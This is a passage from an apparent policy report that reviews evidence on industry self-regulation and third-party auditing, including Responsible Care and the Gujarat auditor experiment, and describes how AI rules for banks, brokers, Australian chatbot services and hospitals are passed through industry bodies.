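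The estimate changes too much between versions to be quoted as a precise measure of harm. But neither version found a benefit, and neither did King and Lenox, who used a different method. All three analyses relied on companies' self-reported emissions and used the number of employees as a rough substitute for output.

Membership could increase pollution if inspectors pay less attention to firms in a voluntary programme, or if managers treat joining as a substitute for cleaning up. The study was not designed to distinguish between these explanations. It found that the dirtiest plants responded better than the others, possibly because they had the most to learn from other members.

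### Accidents point the other way

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result on safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one worker or put at least three in hospital. Their estimates depend heavily on how they compared the plants.

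| Comparison | Accidents per 100 member plants a year |
|---|---|
| Raw rates for members and non-members | 0.47 more |
| Member plants matched with similar non-member plants | 0.66 fewer |
| Correction with an instrumental variable | 2.99 fewer |

*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, gives raw rates of 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year for members and 1.12 for other plants. The estimate that Responsible Care reduced accidents by 69 percent implies that without the program member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100, nearly four times the rate elsewhere. Member plants were larger and dirtier, so a higher rate is believable, but four times is a lot. Matching, which allows only for differences that researchers can see, implies a cut of about 30 percent. The data contain only 304 accidents, and the 69 percent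 estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. The estimated effect on fatal accidents was not significant.

The larger estimate also relies on an instrument that may not be sound. The law was forcing firms to cut hazardous air pollutants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that firms with a high share of these chemicals joined more readily because they had to clean up anyway, and their data show that pattern. But Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017) report in an appendix to their later study, *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, that firms with a high share in the previous year were less likely to be members. The two studies used different samples and controls, so the reversal does not refute the earlier result, but it weakens the explanation for why firms joined.

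Still, a programme could plausibly reduce accidents without reducing pollution. Chief executives had to sign reports on safety, and executives from leading firms pressed the laggards at regional meetings. Managers can prevent many accidents by paying more attention, and fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs. Cutting toxic emissions often requires expensive new equipment, and several of the chemicals were unregulated, so a company might gain nothing by emitting less of them. On this account, peer pressure works when it pushes firms towards changes that are already profitable, and an association would need stronger powers to make them adopt unprofitable ones.

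### After outside certification began

The association did change the programme. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported King and Lenox's research, the association replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited the research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

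Outside certification of the whole management system began in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to pass audits of their headquarters and plants by accredited firms, and they must renew the certificate every three years. The auditors check that a company has a system for setting environmental goals and measuring progress towards them, but they do not require any particular level of emissions.

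Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared member and non-member plants before and after the change, using data from 1995 to 2010. Emissions fell in both groups. If certification had worked, emissions should have fallen faster among members after 2005. The estimated effect was in that direction but was not statistically significant, and members' emissions remained higher than non-members' throughout.

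This was a preliminary draft, so its estimate may not be final. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) later published a version under the same title with data on 821 plants. The draft also counts every member plant as certified from 2005, although some companies had two more years to complete their audits. Counting plants as certified before they had changed anything would make a real effect look smaller.

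Certification may also have come too late to add much. Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that government rules covered 75 percent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988. An audit of its management system would not lead a company to do much more of what the law already required.

Outside certification has a better record elsewhere. The association modelled its certificate partly on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Vidovic and colleagues consider two studies of that standard, by Potoski and Prakash in 2005 and Toffel in 2006, the most systematic. Both found that certified plants cut their pollution more than uncertified ones. But companies choose whether to seek ISO 14001, so self-selection is a problem here too, whereas Responsible Care required every member to be certified. Results may also depend on who chooses and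 pays the auditor, which researchers tested in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Expulsion and government inspection

Responsible Care expelled no companies during the years that King and Lenox studied, so their data can't show what expulsion would have achieved. They inferred, partly from a comparison with the nuclear power industry, that sanctions matter. In that industry, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish a company that ignored its peers. But nuclear power also had fewer companies and less competition, and either difference could explain its better results.

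In 2003, Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four American trade association programmes, run for chemical makers, chemical distributors, textile manufacturers and the forest and paper industry, to see whether firms that polluted more than others in their industry were more likely to join. Their results suggest that dirtier firms were drawn to programmes that did not expel members, and that a believable threat of expulsion prevented this. But four programmes are very few, and they differed in much more than their penalties. The comparison also doesn't show whether joining made firms cleaner, since a programme with strict penalties could simply attract firms that were already clean.

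Trade associations also adopt such codes selectively. As Nash explains in a chapter on these codes, they have emerged only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy, where firms have a shared reputation to repair. An industry that the public trusts would have less reason to police itself, so the results from the chemical industry may overstate how well a code would work there.

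Government inspection is easier to study because its intensity varies from plant to plant. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined American plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency and promised to police themselves in return for lower penalties. These plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and less likely if they had a poor compliance record or had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment.

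Inspections helped and threats did not, perhaps because regular inspections continue after a plant makes a promise and can reveal whether the plant has kept it. A plant that makes a promise under threat may only want the threat to go away. Self-selection may also explain part of the pattern, since managers who volunteer without being threatened are probably more willing to comply. Either way, the result offers little hope to a government that wants to reform its worst firms by letting them regulate themselves.

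### Voluntary codes and legal duties

These studies did not measure how well an association passes on legal duties. Responsible Care asked members to go beyond the law, which also bound non-members, so the difference between the two groups reflects extra effort, not whether members understood their legal obligations better. Free-riding should matter less when the duty is binding, because a firm that ignores the association's instructions can still face a government penalty. Errors in how the association turns the law into instructions should matter more, and a study of whether members followed its checklist would miss them.

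Guidance is also harder to confine to members than a badge is. If non-members download the same manual and improve as much as members do, a comparison of the two groups will show no effect even though the manual worked. Researchers would do better to compare firms that received the guidance early with similar firms that received it later. Government inspectors could check whether firms in both groups comply with the law.

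Of the studies here, Short and Toffel's is the closest to a test of industry associations as channels for regulation, because it concerns plants' compliance with a statute. But those plants made their promises directly to the government, not through an association.

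## Field experiments and surveys of firms

Comparing members with non-members can show that an association made no difference, but not why. Members may never have heard of the duty, or may have distrusted whoever told them about it. The association may have misstated it. Or managers may have understood the duty but ignored it because they expected the auditor to pass them anyway. These failures need different remedies, and surveys and experiments have examined some of them separately.

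### Where small firms get advice

In the Department for Business and Trade's *Business Perceptions Survey 2024*, 51 percent of UK firms said they use a trade association or other business organisation to help them comply with regulation, down from 54 percent in 2022. A research company telephoned 2,000 firms for the department between October 2024 and January 2025. Firms could name several sources of help.

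| Source of help | 1–4 employees | 5–9 | 10–49 | 50–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside advisers or consultants | 66% | 72% | 75% | 81% | 78% |
| Official websites | 57% | 63% | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Trade associations or business organisations | 47% | 55% | 54% | 53% | 50% |
| Inspectors or regulatory officers | 28% | 40% | 47% | 56% | 60% |

The smallest firms are less than half as likely as the largest to get help from an inspector, but almost as likely to use an association. They also need the help more, because only 3 percent have a compliance manager, against 31 percent of the largest firms, and the owner or chief executive often handles compliance. These differences are a good reason for a regulator to use associations, though more than half of the smallest firms don't use one. In hotels and catering, only 40 percent of firms use an association, while 58 percent get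 help from inspectors, so a regulator that relied on associations there would miss many firms it could reach directly.

These figures measure use rather than trust, and use could mean a weekly call to a helpline or an occasional glance at a newsletter. When the interviewers asked firms with paid advisers why they used them, 76 percent said they wanted independent advice. A trade association may have trouble offering that, although some firms probably meant independence from the government.

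Firms can also learn their duties without knowing much about the regulator. The *Business Perceptions Survey Final Report* from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that firms generally understood their main responsibilities but had limited awareness of the CMA. They understood technical subjects such as merger rules less well, and an intermediary that explains the rules would be most useful there. The finding does not show who taught firms their main responsibilities.

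The *ESENER 2019 overview report*, from the European Union's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), also covers sources of safety advice. The survey covered 45,420 workplaces in 33 countries, with samples ranging from about 450 in Malta to 2,250 in the largest countries. That makes it better than the UK survey for comparing countries, but it leaves out workplaces with fewer than five employees. Interviewers also spoke to whoever knew most about safety at each workplace, and that person may know of advice that never reached anyone else.

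### A safety discount for New Zealand farmers

Owners of small firms rarely seek safety advice, and many are wary of inspectors. Researchers have therefore proposed reaching them through organisations they already deal with, such as accountants, suppliers and business associations. Olsen and Hasle (2015), in *The role of intermediaries in delivering an occupational health and safety programme*, studied a New Zealand programme that tried this with farmers.

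The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), New Zealand's public accident insurer, introduced a safety discount in 2006. A firm with fewer than ten employees in a dangerous industry could get 10 percent off its insurance levy. To qualify, it had to show that it could manage hazards, usually by sending someone on a course, then assess its own practices and accept that an auditor might visit. In agriculture, ACC relied mainly on FarmSafe, a training provider it had set up with the farmers' association and the industry's training organisation.

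Few farmers took the discount. Uptake peaked in 2011 at 1,045 farms, about 1.2 percent of those eligible. Advertisements and letters brought in hardly anyone. Telephone calls worked better. Personal contact by trainers who already knew the farmers worked better still but took a lot of time.

The scheme also changed in practice. ACC meant the discount to reward better safety management, but FarmSafe's trainers used it to sell their courses. They earned their money from the courses, which the education ministry was funding, so they had little reason to make sure that anyone applied for the discount afterwards. A financial adviser asked ten farming friends whether they had heard of the discount. None had, although two had taken a FarmSafe course. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the totals. By 2010 about four times as many farmers had taken a course as had obtained the discount, though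 the courses had started several years earlier.

When the funding for the courses ended, the trainers stopped recruiting. One was still willing to teach ACC's own shorter workshop but not to recruit farmers for it, because "there's not enough money in it for me to do that". The financial adviser recruited some farmers instead. He charged each of them NZ$100, told them about the saving and submitted their forms. This suited his business, which was cutting clients' costs.

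Olsen and Hasle conclude that intermediaries promote whichever part of a scheme serves their own interests. They base this on 15 interviews. All five farmers they interviewed had obtained the discount, so they could learn little about farmers who had turned it down. Nobody established whether the scheme prevented injuries. A regulator that pays an association for each course it runs can expect many courses, but would have to visit the farms to find out whether they were safer.

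### Information planted in business groups

Olsen and Hasle could describe how a message changed but not measure how far it spread. Cai and Szeidl (2018) could measure the spread in *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance* because they planted the message themselves.

The researchers worked with a government department in Nanchang, a city in southeastern China, which invited recently founded firms to join business associations. They selected 2,820 of the interested firms and randomly put 1,500 of them into groups of about ten. They told the other 1,320 that there was no room. The managers in each group met monthly for a year, typically touring one member's business and then talking for several hours. Average attendance was 87 percent, helped by a certificate that the department gave to managers who came regularly.

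Halfway through the year, the researchers phoned and texted randomly chosen managers about two little-known opportunities: a government grant for the firm, worth up to about $32,000, and a savings product for the manager personally, paying almost 7 percent a year. For each opportunity, they told nobody in some groups, half the members in others, and 80 percent in the rest.

Among group members whom the researchers had not contacted, having at least one informed colleague raised the chance of applying for the grant by 29 percentage points. Directly contacting a manager outside the groups raised it by 37 points. The two figures come from different sets of firms, but they suggest that word of mouth had most of the effect of direct contact. Telling 80 percent of a group did not spread news of the grant noticeably further than telling half of it.

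Competition between members weakened this effect, but only for the grant. An informed colleague raised grant applications by 41 points in groups with fewer competitors and by about 20 in groups with more. Competition made no detectable difference for the savings product, which could not help a rival's business. Managers in competitive groups therefore probably did not just talk less, since that should have slowed the spread of news about both products.

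Firms could either share or withhold what they know about a legal duty. A firm that has to pay for a new safety measure would like its competitors to pay for it too, so it has a reason to tell them about the rule. It has less reason to tell them about a cheap way to comply or about its own near-accident.

To measure trust, Cai and Szeidl also sent 466 of the managers to a single meeting with a different group, and later asked how much each would give another manager in a hypothetical trust game. Managers offered about four times as much to a member of their regular group as to someone from the one-off meeting. An association that brings its members together once a year may therefore build much less trust than one with active local branches, although giving away hypothetical money is easier than acting on a competitor's safety advice.

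The planted message was also unusually easy to pass on, because it was news of a grant that managers could apply for without having heard the details correctly. A safety duty costs firms money, and its details matter. The groups were also small, and their members had volunteered. Firms that ignored the invitation had about half as many employees on average, and may be the ones a regulator finds hardest to reach.

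### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment conducted with the state's pollution regulator. Factories under the existing system reported paying about 24,000 rupees, or roughly $480, for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

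The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also paid the more accurate auditors more. The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

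Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some of those remaining plants. Auditors had reported 7 percent of airborne particle readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 percent above it. Auditors had put 73 percent of these readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found only 19 percent. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal.

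The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest threat from the regulator. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. The false reports therefore came largely from the incentives, not from a few dishonest firms. Some misreporting continued under the new arrangement, with auditors still putting 39 percent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges' readings.

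Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as one package, so they cannot say how much each change contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who is paid a higher fee can still invent readings if nobody repeats the measurements. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency helps an auditor win business even when someone repeats a few readings.

The regulator also had to be willing to act on the reports. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. The audits measured pollution, whereas Responsible Care's certifying auditors checked management systems.

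An association could run a central pool by collecting fees from its members and assigning the auditors. No auditor would then depend on a single client, but every auditor would depend on the association and might be lenient with all its members. It would be safer for the regulator to assign the auditors and arrange the repeat measurements, and for the association to collect the fees at most. Auditors chosen by the AI developers they audit would have the same conflict of interest.

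### A trial of the association itself

None of these studies randomly varied whether a regulator reached firms through a trade association. Researchers could do this when a new duty takes effect, working with established associations that have local branches. They would assign each branch at random to one of three arrangements:

- The regulator writes to the members itself.
- The association sends them the regulator's text, unchanged, under its own name.
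- The association sends guidance that it has written.

Any difference between the first two arrangements would come from the sender, and any difference between the last two from the rewriting. The regulator's text would be public throughout, so every firm would have access to the rule. If members talk as much as the managers in Nanchang did, messages would spread considerably from one arrangement to another, and assigning whole branches instead of single firms would reduce this.

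A few weeks later, interviewers would ask managers whether they had received the message and whether they trusted it. They would then describe a few short cases and ask what the duty required in each. In at least one case, a firm should complete the checklist without meeting the duty, for example by filling in every box on a lift maintenance form without recording anything useful. Finally, inspectors who did not know which message a firm had received would visit a random sample of firms without warning. To test the auditing as well, the researchers could let half the firms under each arrangement choose their own auditors and assign auditors to the rest, as in Gujarat.

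The trial would have to be large. Suppose half of firms comply when the regulator writes to them, and the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 60 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. They would need about 390 firms under each arrangement if every firm behaved independently. But firms in the same branch tend to resemble one another. If inspectors visit ten firms in each branch and the correlation between them is 0.05, the requirement rises by 45 percent, to about 560 firms per arrangement. Three arrangements would therefore need roughly 1,700 firms in 170 branches, before allowing for firms that drop out or for the smaller differences between auditors.

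A trial on this scale is feasible with government help. Cai and Szeidl's experiment was larger, and Innovations for Poverty Action's *Networking to Improve Business Performance in China* reports that the provincial authorities later extended the meetings to another 5,000 firms. Few associations have 170 branches, so several would probably have to take part. That would be an advantage, because a trial with one association would test only that association as a channel.

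Associations that knew researchers were watching might write more careful guidance than usual. Those that had lobbied against the duty might refuse to take part, so the results would cover only the more cooperative ones. A regulator could reduce refusals by endorsing guidance only from associations that agree to let researchers test it.

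## AI rules already passing through industry bodies

Governments already send AI rules through industry bodies, without having waited for a trial like this. Most of these rules apply to *deployers*, firms such as banks and hospitals that use AI systems in their own products or operations, and only a few apply to the companies that train the models. The industry bodies have issued many documents, but there is much less evidence that firms have changed how they work. The best of that evidence comes from Australia.

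### Controls for American banks

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in January 2023. NIST wrote it for organisations of every kind, so it is very general. For example, one of its 72 recommended outcomes is that an organisation understands, manages and documents the legal requirements involving AI, which is too general for a bank manager deciding whether to approve a chatbot.

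The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, released in February 2026, is more detailed. According to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*, a bank first answers a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI. It then uses a matrix of 230 control objectives, about three for each of NIST's outcomes. The objectives are sorted by stage of adoption, so a bank trying out one tool has less to do than one that uses AI throughout its business. The framework also includes a guidebook and a reference guide.

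A control objective describes something a firm should have in place. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* explains that many objectives specify how a system should behave, who is responsible for it, and what evidence should satisfy an auditor. An invented example is that every AI system has a named owner who reviews its errors each quarter, and the evidence might be a list of owners and their signed reviews. A bank can act on this much more easily than on NIST's text, but it has the same weakness as the lift company's form, because an owner can sign a review without looking at any errors.

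The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit backed by financial firms, published the framework. Taft's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* reports that the US Treasury led the partnership behind it, which included executives from more than 100 financial institutions, along with federal and state regulators. The Treasury then released the framework with a glossary of AI terms. Young's *AI In The Crosshairs* (2026) presents it as guidance from the Treasury's partnership, although the partnership calls the text "industry-led". The Treasury's name may make banks take the framework more seriously, but the release gave it no legal effect, unlike the British Treasury's approval of money-laundering guidance.

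A bank that ignores the framework breaks no law. In *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), ZwillGen still expects the framework to become an important reference for bank examiners, internal auditors and people negotiating contracts, even if no regulator formally adopts it. If so, banks are worse off than firms that follow guidance confirmed by the FCA, because an examiner may ask why they left out a control, but no regulator has promised them protection for including it.

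Through these contracts, a framework for deployers could also put pressure on AI developers without any regulator contacting them. A bank that has to produce evidence about an AI system it bought will ask the supplier for some of that evidence, and a large bank may refuse to buy without it. A small bank has much less bargaining power, so a leading AI company would probably offer it the standard terms.

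The figure of more than 100 institutions shows how many contributed to the framework, not how many use it. Much of the commentary comes from law firms and consultants, who benefit when clients think they need help. KPMG, for example, published *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), a guide by staff who had contributed to the framework. Bank examiners could provide better evidence by recording which controls each bank had before February 2026, checking again a year or two later, and seeing whether banks that added controls also caught more of their AI systems' mistakes.

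### Advice to brokers from a body that can punish them

FINRA's advice has more force, because FINRA can fine or expel the brokerages that receive it. In December 2025 it published its annual oversight report for 2026, which gave generative AI its own section for the first time. The report describes FINRA's rules as "technologically neutral", according to Greenberg Traurig's *Providing Useful Tools FINRA Releases Its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). If a brokerage's chatbot tells a customer that a fund cannot lose money, the rule against misleading customers applies just as it would if an employee had written the message.

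FINRA also suggests that firms comply by testing generative AI tools for accuracy, reliability and privacy before relying on them, and then monitoring prompts and answers. DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) adds that FINRA expects firms to adapt their written supervisory procedures, the internal manuals that set out who checks whose work. The report also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, but InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* lists summarising long documents and extracting data from them as firms' most common uses of generative AI.

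These suggestions are not new rules, so a brokerage can choose another way to supervise its chatbot, though it must still supervise it. Goodwin's *FINRA's Annual Guidance Spotlights AI* (2026) says the report signals where FINRA will direct its examiners, so in practice the suggestions may influence firms more than their status implies. A compliance officer who expects an examiner to ask about prompt monitoring will probably start monitoring prompts. An annual report like this doesn't need the SEC approval that most FINRA rules do, so FINRA can influence firms' behaviour with less oversight than usual.

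FINRA released the report earlier than usual after members said they found it valuable for planning. Dewan's *FINRA Annual Regulatory Oversight Report Highlights GenAI and Cyber Threats* summarises FINRA's remarks that members use the report to look for gaps in their compliance programmes and to train staff. These remarks are some evidence that people read the report, but they come from its publisher, and a firm can train staff without changing how it supervises a chatbot.

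FINRA is well placed to find out more, because its examiners already inspect brokerages. They could check how many firms tested their AI tools before the report and how many did so a year later. An increase would show that conduct had changed, but not that the report caused the change, since firms are gaining experience with AI anyway.

### How Australian associations came to write rules for chatbots

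Australia has gone furthest in letting industry associations draft binding rules on AI. Parliament required the eSafety Commissioner to ask industry for a draft before writing a standard herself. In July 2024 she sent notices asking five associations for codes to protect children from pornography and other harmful material. The associations represent mobile networks, telecoms companies, electronics suppliers, internet companies and game makers. She also published a paper of suggested measures, so the associations knew roughly what she wanted before they started drafting.

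The associations consulted the public for a month that autumn and submitted their drafts in February and March 2025. In April, the Commissioner rejected the drafts in a letter that covered chatbots as well as pornography. In *eSafety receives final draft industry codes to protect children from porn*, the eSafety Commissioner complained that the drafts relied too much on parents to switch on protections that should have been on by default. She also said they lacked age checks in important places and did too little about chatbots that simulate sexual relationships with children.

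The associations revised the codes, but the eSafety Commissioner found that the new provisions on companion chatbots did not cover chatbots built into social media and messaging services, according to her *Background to the Age-Restricted Codes*. She asked for more changes in June, and the associations submitted final drafts on 4 July. She had already registered three codes in June and registered the other six, including those that cover chatbots, on 9 September 2025.

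The regulator therefore had a good deal of influence on the chatbot rules, although the associations wrote the text. Four of the associations hold the copyright in the messaging code, and the eSafety Commissioner's *Relevant Electronic Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025) tells readers to ask them for permission before reproducing it.

The Commissioner had already rejected two industry drafts covering the most harmful material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist propaganda, and replaced them with her own standards in 2024. One of these, the eSafety Commissioner's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), covers many AI websites and apps, including those that generate child abuse images. Industry-written rules cover services that show pornography to children.

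Codes and standards are enforced differently. The eSafety Commissioner's *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025) explains that the Commissioner can seek a court penalty as soon as a company breaches a standard. If a company breaches a code, she may first have to direct it to comply, and can seek a penalty if it ignores the direction. This gives a careless company a chance to correct its mistake, but it also lets a company that knew the rule wait until it is caught before complying.

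### What the codes require of AI services

The code for websites and apps restricts AI-generated material that contains pornography or other highly sexual content, encouragement of self-harm, extreme violence, or instructions for violence. Under the eSafety Commissioner's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025), a provider's obligations depend on the kind of service.

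| AI service | Treatment under the code |
|---|---|
| Exists solely or mainly to generate a restricted kind of material | Top risk tier for that material, with no assessment |
| Can generate restricted material, but has another main purpose | Provider assesses the risk that children will generate each kind, and assigns a tier |
| Has controls that make the risk "immaterial" | Outside the high-impact category, but the provider usually still has to assess the service |
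| Supplies trained models for businesses to build into their own services | Bottom tier, with no assessment |
| Lets users upload and share models | No assessment, but the provider must tell customers to obey content laws and act against those who don't |

The Commissioner interprets "immaterial" strictly in her guidance. A risk can be immaterial because the harm would be small or because it is very unlikely. She considers this kind of harm almost always significant, so a provider has to show that its service is very unlikely to generate the material. She adds that even general-purpose services that ban such material usually carry some risk that users will get around the safeguards. Industry drafted the code, but her guidance narrows it considerably.

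Providers in the top tier can comply mainly by stopping the service from generating the material or by checking users' ages, as the Commissioner explains in Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids*. They must also offer information about mental health and crisis support. Suitable age checks include photo identification, credit cards and software that estimates age from a user's face. Asking users to type in their age is not enough. The Commissioner sets no minimum accuracy for these checks, so each provider decides what error rate it can defend.

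The code also requires top-tier providers to set up a complaints system, review how they handle reports at least once a year, and look for ways to reduce the risk before making any change that would significantly increase it. The codes for social media and messaging have similar rules for *AI companion chatbots*, which simulate personal relationships through human-like conversation.

The table also shows that the code requires little of companies higher up the supply chain. A developer that runs its own chatbot for the public has to assess it. If the same developer sells its model to a business that builds a companion app, the app's provider has most of the obligations. This is partly reasonable, because the app's provider chooses the audience and can check ages. But the developer trained the model, and a small company may not be able to remove everything the model learned.

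### Did the chatbots change?

The codes for AI services took effect on 9 March 2026. A week earlier, Reuters reviewed the 50 most popular text-based AI products. It tried prompts asking for restricted content, read the companies' published policies and contacted the companies. iTnews published the results in *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines*.

| Apparent response a week before the deadline | Products |
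|---|---|
| Had introduced or announced age checks | 9 |
| Filtered the content for everyone, or planned to block Australians | 11 |
| No apparent steps | 30 |

Most of the large companies had begun to comply, including the providers of ChatGPT and Claude. Some smaller companion services said they would comply but gave no details. The review was done before the deadline, so it can't show how many of the 30 acted at the last minute or whether the age checks worked. It is still much better evidence than a count of registered codes, because the reviewers looked at the products.

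The large companies were also easier to reach. Jennifer Duxbury, then head of policy at the internet industry association DIGI, led the drafting of the AI code. She told Reuters that the Commissioner was trying to notify chatbot companies, but that services were ultimately responsible for knowing their legal obligations. The codes bind every company in the relevant part of the industry, including non-members, but that doesn't help an association contact a foreign start-up that has never heard of it. The regulator therefore had to do much of the work of telling companies about the rules the associations had written.

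The Commissioner suggested that she could also reach these companies by pressing search engines and app stores to block AI services that didn't comply. A few large firms would then control access to many small ones, which may be more effective than sending letters to each start-up.

Companies had also changed their services before the codes took effect. In October 2025 the eSafety Commissioner used a separate legal power to question four AI companion providers about child safety. Their answers, which the Commissioner published in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, showed that none had robust age checks between July and September 2025. Two, Nomi and Chub AI, had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation. Chub AI then withdrew from Australia. Character.AI restricted open-ended chat, Chai limited free access, and Character.AI and Nomi made or planned changes to their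 age checks.

These are real changes in conduct, but the codes were not their only cause. The companies knew the codes were coming, and they were also answering direct questions from a regulator, while Character.AI faced lawsuits over its conversations with young users. Comparing each company's Australian service with its service elsewhere would help narrow down the causes. A safeguard that appeared only in Australia probably came from Australian pressure. If it appeared everywhere, it could have had several causes, and the comparison would miss cases in which an Australian rule led a company to change its product worldwide.

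The codes may not last long enough for a thorough study. In November 2026 Parliament passed a *digital duty of care*, which makes online services, including AI chatbots, responsible for preventing serious harm to users. *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions* (Goel, 2026) reports that this single duty replaces the codes and standards and requires risk assessments at least once a year. The new law takes effect in 2027. Under the code for websites and apps, an AI provider's first compliance report isn't due until March 2027 at the earliest, a year after the code took effect. The Commissioner may therefore collect few of these reports before the rules change.

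Replacing the codes does not prove that they failed. The Commissioner called the process an example of successful co-regulation when she registered the last six, but the government wanted one law instead of a collection of codes. DIGI complained that the law was too vague for businesses to know how to comply, according to The Straits Times' *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content*. If DIGI is right, companies will soon want instructions for meeting the new duty, and an industry association is an obvious candidate to write them.

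### Hospitals and the assurance laboratories

In American health care, AI rules pass from a coalition to an accreditor and then to hospitals. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians, had 3,000 members by June 2025, according to AONL's *Joint Commission, Coalition for Health AI partner for AI guidance* (2025). Its members include technology companies that build medical AI and hospitals that buy it.

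CHAI's most controversial idea was a national network of *assurance laboratories*. Several of its leaders and federal health officials proposed it in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023. Each laboratory would test AI tools on data from many kinds of patients and report how well they worked. Most hospitals can't do this themselves. A small rural hospital may not have the data scientists or enough patients to discover that a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, misses too many cases.

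Critics worried that a start-up might have to submit its product to a laboratory run by a competitor or a competitor's partner. Large academic medical centres were most likely to run the laboratories, and several of them develop their own AI tools. Big technology companies also belonged to CHAI, the coalition that would set the laboratories' rules. Republican members of Congress warned of regulatory capture in 2024, and senior health officials in the Trump administration have also opposed giving CHAI a quasi-regulatory role.

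CHAI's supporters replied that the people who know how to test medical AI mostly work at institutions that also build it, so excluding them would leave few competent testers. CHAI's 2024 draft certification rules also required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers. Disclosure would help a hospital decide how far to trust a report, but it would not change what a laboratory gains by being lenient. As in the Gujarat experiment, a laboratory network could assign tools to laboratories at random and have a second laboratory retest some of them. That would address favouritism towards paying clients, but a laboratory with a competing product would need a stricter rule, such as a ban on testing rival products.

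Critics also doubted that central testing would give a hospital enough information to judge a tool. A tool may perform well on a laboratory's data but badly on a hospital's own patients, who may be older or have their records kept differently. Supporters could reasonably answer that a central test would still catch tools that don't work anywhere. Hospitals would need both central and local testing.

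In June 2025, CHAI gained another way to reach hospitals by forming a partnership with the Joint Commission, one of the country's largest health-care accreditors. Hospitals have a strong reason to satisfy the Joint Commission because its accreditation usually lets them take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, without a separate government inspection. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, said in Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* that the Joint Commission's credibility was the main reason for the partnership.

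The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) released their first guidance in September 2025. According to Yoo, Ratican and colleagues in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, it covers how hospitals should govern their AI tools, protect data, report safety incidents and check for bias. It also calls for hospitals to validate tools locally. But the guidance is voluntary, and CHAI says hospitals can interpret it flexibly to suit their circumstances. This makes it easier for hospitals to adopt, but it also means that fewer practices would count as violations.

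In 2026 CHAI released more detailed playbooks, and the Joint Commission began offering a voluntary certificate. Hospitals earn it by showing they have suitable governance, safeguards and monitoring, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Like Responsible Care's certificate, it covers management systems, not results. Well-run hospitals may be the first to apply, which would make the certificate look more effective than it is.

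The certificate could eventually stop being voluntary. National Law Review expects the guidance to influence future accreditation. If the Joint Commission added the guidance to the accreditation that hospitals need for Medicare, hospitals would have a strong reason to follow it, even though it came from a coalition that includes AI suppliers and not from a government agency.

When the partners announced their plans, the Joint Commission (2025) spoke of reaching more than 80 percent of American health-care organisations and programmes. The Joint Commission could use its regular hospital inspections to check whether the organisations it reaches act on the rules. Inspectors might pick one AI tool at each hospital, ask for the results of local testing, and ask whether the hospital had ever switched a tool off because of those results.

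### Singapore and China

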